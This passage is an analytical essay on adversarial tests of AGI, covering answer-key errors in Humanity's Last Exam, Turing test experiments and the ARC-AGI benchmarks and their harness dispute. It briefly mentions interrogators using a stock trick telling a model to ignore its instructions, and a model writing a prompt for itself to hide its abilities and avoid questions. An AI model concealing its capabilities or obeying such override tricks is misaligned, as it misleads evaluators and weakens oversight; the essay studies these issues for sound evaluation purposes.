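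The corrections also affect a second finding from the launch, when Phan and colleagues asked each model how confident it was and found that all of them were badly overconfident. On the changed questions, the corrections reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 63 to 28. In many of these cases, the model had confidently given the right answer and been marked wrong because of an error in the answer key.

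By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 55.5%, on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which uses only the exam's 2,158 text questions. By late October, Artificial Analysis had moved the exam to its list of legacy tests and was using HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions, in its main index.

If between 15% and 25% of the answer keys are wrong, a flawless system would score only about 75% to 85%, so Fable 5's 55.5% is roughly two thirds to three quarters of the achievable score. The rise in scores since early 2025 reflects real progress, but it would be much smaller if measured on all the questions that contributors tried, because at least one of the older models could already answer most of those.

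### What a low score supports

If somebody has checked the answer keys and the model fails again on a second run, a filtered set does prove that the model fails certain questions. Under Legg's rule, one such failure may be enough to show that the model is not an AGI. The percentage score on the filtered set adds little, because Model A scored zero there after scoring 80% on the original questions, and it would also have scored zero if it had started with 99%.

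A filter based only on models' answers doesn't account for how well people do on the same questions. Hardly anyone could answer more than a few questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so a model's failure on them isn't an obvious weakness. Phan and colleagues say that a high score would not by itself suggest AGI. A low score is equally weak evidence against AGI in Legg's minimal sense, which requires only what people can typically do. A low score matters more under Hassabis's definition, which includes the achievements of the greatest scientists, though even they would fail most of the questions outside their own fields.

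*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) brings people into the definition. It proposes a measure called AdvScore, which counts a question as adversarial only if skilled people are more likely than models to get it right. A statistical model estimates both probabilities from the answers of many people and systems, and the question's margin is

*μ* = *P*(skilled person is right) − *P*(model is right)

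If skilled people get a question right 95% of the time and models 40%, the margin is 0.55. If the answer key is wrong, skilled people are marked wrong too, and the margin is close to zero. AdvScore also lowers the margin when highly skilled people disagree, which penalises the kind of question that AFLite tends to keep. AdvScore is a clear improvement on filtering by model failure alone.

The result still depends on who counts as skilled. The hummingbird question might have a large margin if the comparison group is bird anatomists, and almost none if it is educated adults. Educated adults are the fairer choice for a test of general intelligence. The ARC-AGI puzzles follow this approach, since their makers select tasks by testing them on people.

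For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues used a filter that was much more lenient towards models, since one wrong answer from five models with four attempts each was enough. Suppose each model gets a certain question right 90% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

so the question has an 88% chance of getting in. Even a question that every model gets right 99% of the time has an 18% chance. The top five models' scores of 96% to 98% therefore owe something to a filter that let in many questions models usually get right, just as the single-digit scores at the launch of Humanity's Last Exam owed something to a filter that let in almost none.

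## Conversation with an expert questioner

In a live conversation, a questioner can follow up on a suspicious answer. A filtered test doesn't allow this because its questions are fixed before the system takes it. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test built around such a questioner, which he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell which is which.

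The Turing test was the first adversarial test of general intelligence. The interrogator tries to expose the machine and can ask about anything, from poetry to chess. Turing didn't say who the interrogators should be or how much they should know. He predicted that around the year 2000, the average interrogator would correctly identify the machine no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. People often treat these figures as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the prediction is separate from the test.

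### What a few questions can reveal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1985 that the test is harder than it looks. A few well-chosen questions can probe an enormous range of abilities, because no one can prepare for every question that might come up. For example, suppose a machine reads that a council refused some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. "They" means the council, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Grammar alone doesn't show which is meant, so the machine has to know something about councils, protests and what each side wants. Dennett concluded that a machine could pass an unrestricted test only if it could also do a great many other intelligent things.

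His argument depends on the questioner inventing new questions. Researchers later collected sentences of this kind into fixed tests, and developers can train a system on similar sentences.

Robert French objected in 1990 that some questions reveal only whether the player has lived a human life. For example, a questioner could ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. People have never studied such things, but they give broadly similar ratings because they have similar bodies and habits. The questioner could collect ratings from many people beforehand and then check which player's answers fit. A being from another planet might be as intelligent as we are and still fail. French therefore called the test a guarantee of "culturally-oriented human intelligence" (quoted in Hernández-Orallo, 2020, *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing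 Test*).

French was right that an unusual rating doesn't show that the machine lacks an ability, because there is no correct rating for a cereal name, only a typically human one. His claim that a computer without human experience would always be found out now looks too strong. Language models are trained on a great deal of text written by people with bodies. In one test among rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or training discipline. In the larger studies below, though, questions about physical experience didn't help people spot the machine. None of these studies used French's method of comparing ratings with those of a large sample of people, so a careful questioner might still succeed with it.

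### Conversations of five and fifteen minutes

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full description of the experiments in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen first released the results of the five-minute tests in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at one university and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person spent four rounds as interrogator and four as the human player. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then had to decide which was human.

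Some models received only a basic prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and supplied the rules and some recent news. Others also received a persona: a young, introverted person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators could spot a weak machine. This is how often they took each system for the human:

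| System | Persona? | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A system that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly higher than that in both groups, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual person. In earlier three-party tests, people had identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

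Every system in the table fooled the students less often than the Prolific volunteers. The students may have benefited from sharing a campus with the human player, since they could ask about local lunch spots, but they also did better with nearly every kind of question. Whether a machine passes can therefore depend on who questions it. Llama without a persona, for example, scored close to 50% with the Prolific volunteers and far below that with the students.

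Most interrogators made little use of their freedom to ask anything. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick to override a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. These tactics were rare, and it isn't clear whether they improved accuracy or whether better interrogators happened to use them. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful.

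Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time, some of them because it was rude or sarcastic, which didn't fit their idea of an AI. People who make this mistake so often are a poor substitute for the skilled testers that Hassabis and Legg have in mind.

Jones and Bergen then gave 205 new Prolific volunteers 15 minutes per game. The conversations contained nearly three times as many messages, but interrogators still took Llama for the human 56% of the time and GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, 59% of the time. They chose ELIZA in 17% of games. More time alone doesn't seem to make ordinary people good questioners.

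### A longer test in Finnish

For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran an untimed version in Finnish in May 2026. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

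This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The median judge asked only five questions, despite the long sessions. The researchers counted the model as passing if the judges did not do significantly better than chance, which is more likely in a small study. With 36 verdicts, the margin of error includes an accuracy of about two thirds. The model also received the length of the human's answer and matched it.

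Sixteen judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, on 23 occasions in all. They were right twice and wrong 15 times, because colloquial Finnish usually came from the model. Judges did best when they relied on what they knew or believed about the limits of language models, although this could be due to chance. That suggests AI experts would be better questioners, but Jones and Bergen found no link between accuracy and how much people said they knew about language models.

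Neither study recruited experts. Jones and Bergen suggest that future studies do so, run sessions of an hour or more, reward correct answers, and offer practice with feedback. Text-only games also prevent questioners from asking about pictures, where the best models of late 2026 made most of their mistakes on Humanity's First Exam.

### The bet and the forecasting questions

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, with the winnings going to charity, that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, spending two hours on each, for a total of 24 hours. A committee representing both sides picks the judges, who needn't be experts and can't use AI to help them.

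The computer has to pass two tests. At least two of the three judges must say that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people. Even a person who secretly took the computer's place would fail the ranking test half the time if nobody tied, because passing would require finishing in the top two of four.

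Kurzweil did not claim victory in 2014, when the organisers of a competition announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, had passed the Turing test. He found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The bet was still open in April 2026, and the 15-minute games don't settle it. In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass in time (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*).

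Metaculus also uses a Turing test as one of four conditions in its main question about when the first general AI will arrive. A copy of the question, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single system that can:

1. "reliably pass a 2-hour, adversarial Turing test" in which players can send text, images and audio;
2. assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using suitable robotic equipment;
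3. average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions by Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject;
4. solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS on the first attempt.

"Adversarial" here means that judges must ask "interesting and difficult questions, designed to advantage human participants" and try to expose the computer. The system must pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough. The forecasting question can also resolve if the developers credibly state that their system meets the conditions, even if nobody has held the conversation.

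By March 2026 Metaculus had dropped the 75% minimum for each subject, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, so a high average can again hide failures in individual subjects. The exam set covers 57 subjects, and a system could score zero in five of them, get everything else right and still average 91%. The forecast at that time was September 2032, but it predates the autumn's models and may be out of date.

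The closest match to Legg's idea of skilled testers is a separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). All judges and human players must be experts on current AI and how it fails, and the conversation must last at least two hours. The pass mark is lenient, since the machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human players, or one in five. That seems sensible, because a judge ranking six real people at random would place any given person above at least one other five times in six. In October 2025, the forecast for a first pass was May 2029.

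### Why seeming human is the wrong target

GPT-4.5 scored 73% when instructed to adopt a persona and 36% without one, though its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same. A test of general intelligence shouldn't be so sensitive to conversational style, such as whether the system uses slang.

The machine can fail by being too capable. If a questioner asks for the product of two 20-digit numbers, an instant correct answer gives the machine away. In Jones and Bergen's games, a player's lack of knowledge was one of the most reliable reasons for choosing that player as the human. The prompt in the Finnish study told the model that it need not seem intelligent and could forget details or avoid questions. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote that prompt when the researchers asked for one, so by 2026 a model could work out that it should hide its abilities. Andrew Ng notes in *How to test for artificial general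 intelligence* that programs in the Loebner Prize, a long-running Turing test competition, needed to imitate typing errors to fool the judges.

People can fail this test too. The human players lost 73% of their games against GPT-4.5, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. They matched the interrogators' idea of a human less well than GPT-4.5 did.

Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone can't explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This shows that the models are good at conversation, which is a real ability, and social cognition is one of the ten faculties in Google DeepMind's framework. But the result supports a claim about general intelligence only if the interrogators judge by intelligence, and they mostly judged by style and the flow of the conversation. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than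 Real Humans* reports that Bergen himself says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

A machine would have less knowledge to hide if its human opponent were stronger. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. If that person could ask a medieval historian, for example, the machine wouldn't need to hide its knowledge of medieval law, but it would still have to hide its speed and lie about having had a childhood.

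### Keeping the questioner and dropping the disguise

Hernández-Orallo proposes removing the human player. In what he calls adversarial testing, the tester sets the machine a task and uses the result to choose the next one. The machine tries to do well on the tasks and does not have to imitate anyone.

His tester looks for the most informative tasks, which are not necessarily the ones the machine fails. If the tester thinks the machine will succeed with probability *p*, the expected information from the result, in bits, is

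*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and only 0.08 bits when *p* is 0.99. A tester who wants to measure the machine's level should therefore set tasks that it has about an even chance of completing. But this is a poor way to find an obvious weakness, because the tester would skip the easy tasks, on which a failure would be most revealing. Hernández-Orallo partly allows for this by also valuing tasks that look easy for the machine but that it fails. In one of his examples, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600.

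He also wants machines to replace the human testers. Checking whether a robot has left a maze is easy, but judging a translated poem takes skill, and he expects people to fall behind as systems improve. The evidence on machine testers is mixed. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models judged whether spoken conversations involved a machine. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people, and the best model was right 63% of the time. But the models judged finished conversations and couldn't ask questions. Machine judges can't ask questions in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) either, which tests them on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games. In the attack on KataGo, a machine could choose its own moves, and it found a flaw that human players had missed for three years.

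Legg's test counts only failures on things people can typically do, so someone still has to test people on the same tasks. This makes Hernández-Orallo's case for abandoning human performance as the standard less convincing here than it is for self-driving cars. He is right that it would be absurd to aim for a car that drives like an average person when we can measure accidents directly.

*How to benchmark AGI*, a paper from a 2024 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, replaces imitation with a contest called the Adversarial Game. The system plays against people, and it counts as AGI if and only if it can win consistently. The paper argues that earlier definitions of AGI are special cases of this game. Hiding its abilities would not help the system win. However, a contest usually measures superiority. Two equally able players would each win about half the time, so a system that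 matched people exactly would not win consistently. The game therefore suits definitions that require machines to outperform people better than it suits Legg's minimal AGI.

Ng's Turing-AGI Test still compares the system with a skilled worker, but on the quality of their work. Each gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. The judge might spend the first part of the test training the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The system is allowed to work quickly, know more than any human and admit to being a machine.

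Several days of training and feedback also let the judge see whether the system learns from its mistakes, which a five-minute chat can hardly show. But a few days in a call centre test a narrow range of abilities, and Ng's judge designs a job without necessarily looking for a flaw. To make the test properly adversarial, the judge could change the work each day to target the previous day's mistakes. For instance, if the system forgot a customer's complaint on Monday, Tuesday's calls could all require it to remember what customers had said.

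## Tests built to be easy for people and hard for machines: the ARC-AGI series

The makers of the ARC-AGI tests look for tasks that ordinary people find easy and the best AI systems fail. They publish these tasks as a test, and start again once systems can do them. They have had seven years to find weaknesses, while a judge who changes the work each day has only a few days. François Chollet released the first version in 2019 with a paper that defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. He later started the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop, and it released the second and third versions and now runs the series. Each version is based on a guess about what machines still lack.

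### Coloured grids: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

A task in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells by 30. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grid might contain several green outlines, some with gaps, and the second might contain the same outlines with the closed ones filled in yellow. Most people would see this rule at once. The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that an object stays the same object when it moves.

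Every task has its own rule and only a handful of examples, so memorising old tasks shouldn't help. Chollet wanted to expose systems that could only repeat what they had practised, and for five years the test did this well. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger hardly helped. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper introducing the third version, reports that even in March 2026, language models that answered without a reasoning stage did poorly.

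The gains came from systems that adapt while they work on a task. In 2024, contest teams reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on the task it is trying to solve. That December, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, did so well that ARC Prize said in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. By autumn 2026, several models had reached 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

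ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required longer reasoning. A task may require the test-taker to combine several rules, apply them in sequence or treat a shape as a symbol. For instance, a key in one corner might pair small shapes with colours, and the test-taker has to recolour the large shapes to match the key, then stack them by size. People took about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version.

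The test was based on a guess that reasoning models would fail when the reasoning got deeper. That guess held for about a year. ARC Prize (2025) reported that in December 2025 the best model scored 37.6% and the best system that repeatedly revised a model's answers scored 54%. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% the following July. The contest entries, which have to run offline, caught up more slowly. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks in the results of 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winners.

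### Signs that models had practised the format

Keeping test tasks secret doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones, and ARC Prize found signs that this had happened. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's written reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Models receive the grids as digits, and the prompt didn't include the name ARC-AGI or a key to the colours, but Gemini used ARC-AGI's colour code. Randomly matching ten colour names to ten digits would get both of these right 1 time in 90.

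So the model's training data almost certainly included the format. It is unclear how much this raised its score, since the model could have learned the colour code from public writing about the test. ARC Prize believes the training went much further, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model create and solve millions of grid tasks, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

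Small systems made for the test are further evidence that a good score doesn't require broad ability. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The best general model had scored only slightly higher a year earlier, though on a different set of tasks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, at a cost of $0.000035 per task.

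The Decoder concluded that ARC-AGI had ended up like other benchmarks, because companies will optimise for any target that brings publicity and prize money. This explains the contest entries well, but it explains less of the progress in general models, which became much better at programming and mathematics over the same period.

### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

The first two versions give the test-taker all the information at the start, but ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, requires the test-taker to find it. Each task is a small video game on a screen of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal without instructions.

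A game might have a key that moves a small square to the left, a striped tile that rotates a pattern in the corner of the screen when stepped on, and a door that opens only when this pattern matches the one drawn on it. The player has to discover these rules by trying things. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions are no advantage.

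ARC Prize wanted to test four abilities: exploring, building a model of how a game works, working out its goal, and planning how to reach it. It set up its own game studio and barred the designers from using letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has a four-character code because its real name might hint at the goal.

The designers checked that two games were really different by asking whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If the separate programs have 200 lines each, for example, a joint program of 200 lines or fewer suggests that the games are too similar. This is a good check against near-copies, but it compares only two games at a time, so it could miss a modest amount of structure shared across the whole collection, which a system could learn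 to exploit.

Another check was meant to prevent wins by luck. A program pressed random buttons for up to a million steps, and it was not supposed to win any level after the tutorial. The designers also mapped the possible states of each level to estimate how often random play would succeed, and aimed for no more than 1 time in 10,000. They allowed a higher rate for tutorials, such as the first level of the public game ls20, which random play wins once in 355 attempts.

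The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. It calls half of the private games semi-private and uses them to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The other half are for the contest. After its experience with the grids, the foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics. It also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that a public score is not evidence of general intelligence.

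Special preparation still helped despite these precautions. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with a purpose-built system, which scored 72.56% on games that only a small group of people had seen. The developers of general models could also have prepared, by training on invented games of the same kind, and nobody can tell from a score alone whether they did.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

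ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them completed every level. Many games were completed by six or more people, but a game could qualify even if eight of the ten failed, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game.

A hard game can also get in by luck. If each person has only a 10% chance of finishing a certain game, the chance that at least two of the ten finish it is

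1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26

so about a quarter of such games would qualify. The foundation tested 414 candidates and ended up with 135 games, which leaves plenty of room for this to happen. We can't tell from the rule how many of the 135 are of this kind.

Judging by the foundation's own data, the average person gets well into a game without finishing it. In 340 recorded sessions on the public games, people completed 1,614 levels, or about 4.7 per session, and the design rules require at least six levels per game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the scale used for machines.

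The testers were not a representative sample either. They came to a testing centre in San Francisco for a 90-minute session and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of a few people who clicked through the games with little effort, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out what people can do, but raises the human results somewhat.

The earlier versions used a similar standard. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task. These scores are strong evidence that the tasks were easy for those two people, but two is a very small comparison group. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people tried each task, and at least two had to solve it.

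Under Legg's test, a machine's failure counts when people can typically do the task. A game that six or eight people in ten finish meets that condition fairly well, but a game that only two people finished does not. Reporting machines' scores separately for the games that nearly everyone finished would be more useful, because a failure on one of those would be an obvious weakness.

### How the scoring works

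In a 2025 preview contest, the winning system scored 12.58%, mainly by searching for actions that changed the screen and trying them until something worked. According to the podcaster Tim Scarfe, who interviewed its makers, this approach failed once the organisers began to score efficiency. ARC Prize now counts the moves a system needs on a level, but not its reasoning, and compares the total with how many moves people needed when they were also playing for the first time.

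If people need *h* actions for a level and the system needs *a*, its score for that level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

The human figure is the median among the testers who completed the level (the third best if there were four). Testers who gave up don't affect it. For a level that takes people 10 actions, the scores are:

| System's actions | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
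| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

The last row is ARC Prize's own example, but it can't occur in an official run because the foundation stops a model on any level where it has used five times the human number of actions. The foundation does this because testing a model can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Later levels count for more. The published formula assumes a game with five levels, in which the first, a tutorial, contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that finished only the first level of every game, using twice as many actions as people, would score 0.25/15, or about 1.7%. The models of March 2026 scored 0.5% or less. They must have failed most of the tutorials or needed far more actions than people did, so harsh scoring alone does not explain their low scores.

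ARC Prize describes the maximum level score inconsistently. The formula limits *h*/*a* to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of 132%, but the explanation in the same paper gives the maximum as 115%. A game's total score can't exceed 100%, so the difference matters only for systems near the top. Under either maximum, a system can score 100% for a game without being as efficient as people on every level. If it earns the maximum on the last two levels of a five-level game, it can use 39% more actions than people on each of the first three and still score 100% under the formula. With a maximum of 115%, it could use only about 14% more.

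### From half a per cent to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed below 1% through the spring. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models playing, and both had scored below 0.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to OpenAI, the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem about networks. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the result "scandalous". Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later, and GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score in September.

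ARC Prize has used two harnesses. With the standard one, a model keeps only its own notes from move to move. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning and summarises older parts of a long conversation.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
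| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores of the last three models come from Faisal's account of the December results. ARC Prize's table gives a single, higher figure for each.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and the 62.7% Astra scored on the same harness. That is still a gain of 54.9 percentage points in two months, which the harness can't explain.

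At least one current model still has this weakness. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A system can therefore be very good at finding rules in grids and still do very poorly in a game it has to explore, at least under ARC Prize's test conditions.

### The dispute over the harness

At the launch, ARC Prize announced that its official leaderboard would not use a harness, though in practice it used a very simple one, with a short prompt and a record of the game. The foundation argued that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help with a new task, and that a score achieved with a specially designed harness partly measures the intelligence of the harness's designers.

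ARC Prize also concluded from an experiment that gains on games a harness's designers had seen don't carry over to new ones. A team at Duke University had built a harness that let a model search its record of past moves by writing code, and had developed it on three public games. ARC Prize then tried it on the rest. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a game called TR87, but stayed at 0% on another game called BP35. These results don't support the conclusion very well, because the team hadn't worked with either game and the gain still carried over to TR87.

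In July, OpenAI objected to the official harness, which discarded its model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had access to its earlier moves and brief notes about them, but not to the plans and insights that had led to them. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold no more than about 42 screens.

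OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize later added the Provider Adapter, and it now accepts results from either harness on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

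OpenAI has the stronger case if we want to know what the system can do. The people tested could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so a machine should be allowed to as well. ARC Prize said it wanted to test systems that nobody had specially prepared for the games, through a general-use interface. Settings that OpenAI already uses in its everyday products meet that condition.

The standard score still measures a real ability. The launch prompt said that a model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so a model could have written its plans there, though the prompt didn't say that everything else would be lost. Someone who knew she would forget everything between moves would take careful notes. Astra did this far better than Sol but still lost more than a third of its score when it had to rely on its notes. Few users will put a model in that position, so this is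 a minor weakness.

OpenAI's explanation is also incomplete. Sol scored 38.3% with the better settings, below OpenAI's own estimate for the average person, so the July model had a real weakness in addition to the one the harness created. And because OpenAI changed both settings in its headline comparison, we can't tell how much each contributed.

With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. ARC Prize reports that with the adapter, it scored at least 98% at every level from medium to maximum, and TNW adds that it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's benefit probably came from a better record of the game. Extra reasoning seems to help mainly when the model has to work out the game again at every move.

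Harnesses that outsiders build specifically for these games raise a different problem. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against earlier play, and use it to plan their moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, this method scored 99% on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several similar systems, including one that scored 99% for only $400. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

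These results show that the older models had more of the necessary abilities than their official scores suggested. They are weaker evidence that the models were general, because the designers supplied a strategy that suits this kind of game and the public games are easier than the private ones. Zeng and colleagues also reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the total.

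In March, ARC Prize predicted that the best ideas from such harnesses would eventually become part of the models. This had partly happened by September. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. When a model does this without a special harness, we can credit the model rather than the harness, although we still can't tell whether its developers trained it on similar games.

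The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by 2 with the adapter. The adapter score is the better one to use for a claim about AGI, as long as customers get the same settings. A company choosing between models should look at scores from the harness that is closer to how it will use them.

### The residual gap and ARC-AGI-4

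ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It doesn't treat a perfect score on any one version of ARC-AGI as proof that a system meets this standard. The tests are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current systems and the standard. Because that gap changes as systems improve, ARC Prize has to design each new version to locate it again.

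Tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines have become harder to find. The first version of ARC-AGI lasted about five years before reasoning models did well on it, the second a little over a year, and the third just over five months. Faster progress is probably the main reason, but part of the gap between people and models on the third version also came from the harness, so the gap was smaller than it looked. The guess that machines couldn't explore an unfamiliar game efficiently was right about the models of March 2026, but by September it was wrong about the best one.

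The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It will test for an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. The ARC Prize team mentions the recent proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and accepts that AI can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally, but it thinks that invention remains.

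This may be hard to reconcile with the principle that the tasks should be easy for people. Most people never have an idea that is new to the world. If ARC-AGI-4 requires such ideas, ordinary people will fail it too, and failing it would be evidence that a machine isn't AGI in Hassabis's sense, but not that it falls short of Legg's minimal AGI. If it requires only everyday invention, such as improvising a tool from whatever is lying around, the designers can still test it on ordinary people. But they would then have to judge answers that nobody anticipated, which is much harder than counting moves in a game.

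## What follows when no one finds a flaw

Suppose a system passes the broad tests, and several hundred skilled people then search for flaws for two months and find none. This suggests that the system probably has no obvious weakness, but only if the testers were capable of finding one. Testers who would miss a weakness will find nothing whether or not it exists.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of scientific evidence on this point. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has survived a severe test, one that would probably have exposed a flaw in the claim if there were one. She gives the example of weighing herself before and after a trip. Before the trip, her three scales agree, and all of them register the extra three pounds when she holds three one-pound books. Afterward, all three show that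 she has gained at least four pounds. Any one scale could be wrong, but it would be a strange coincidence if all three weighed the books correctly and were wrong only about her weight.

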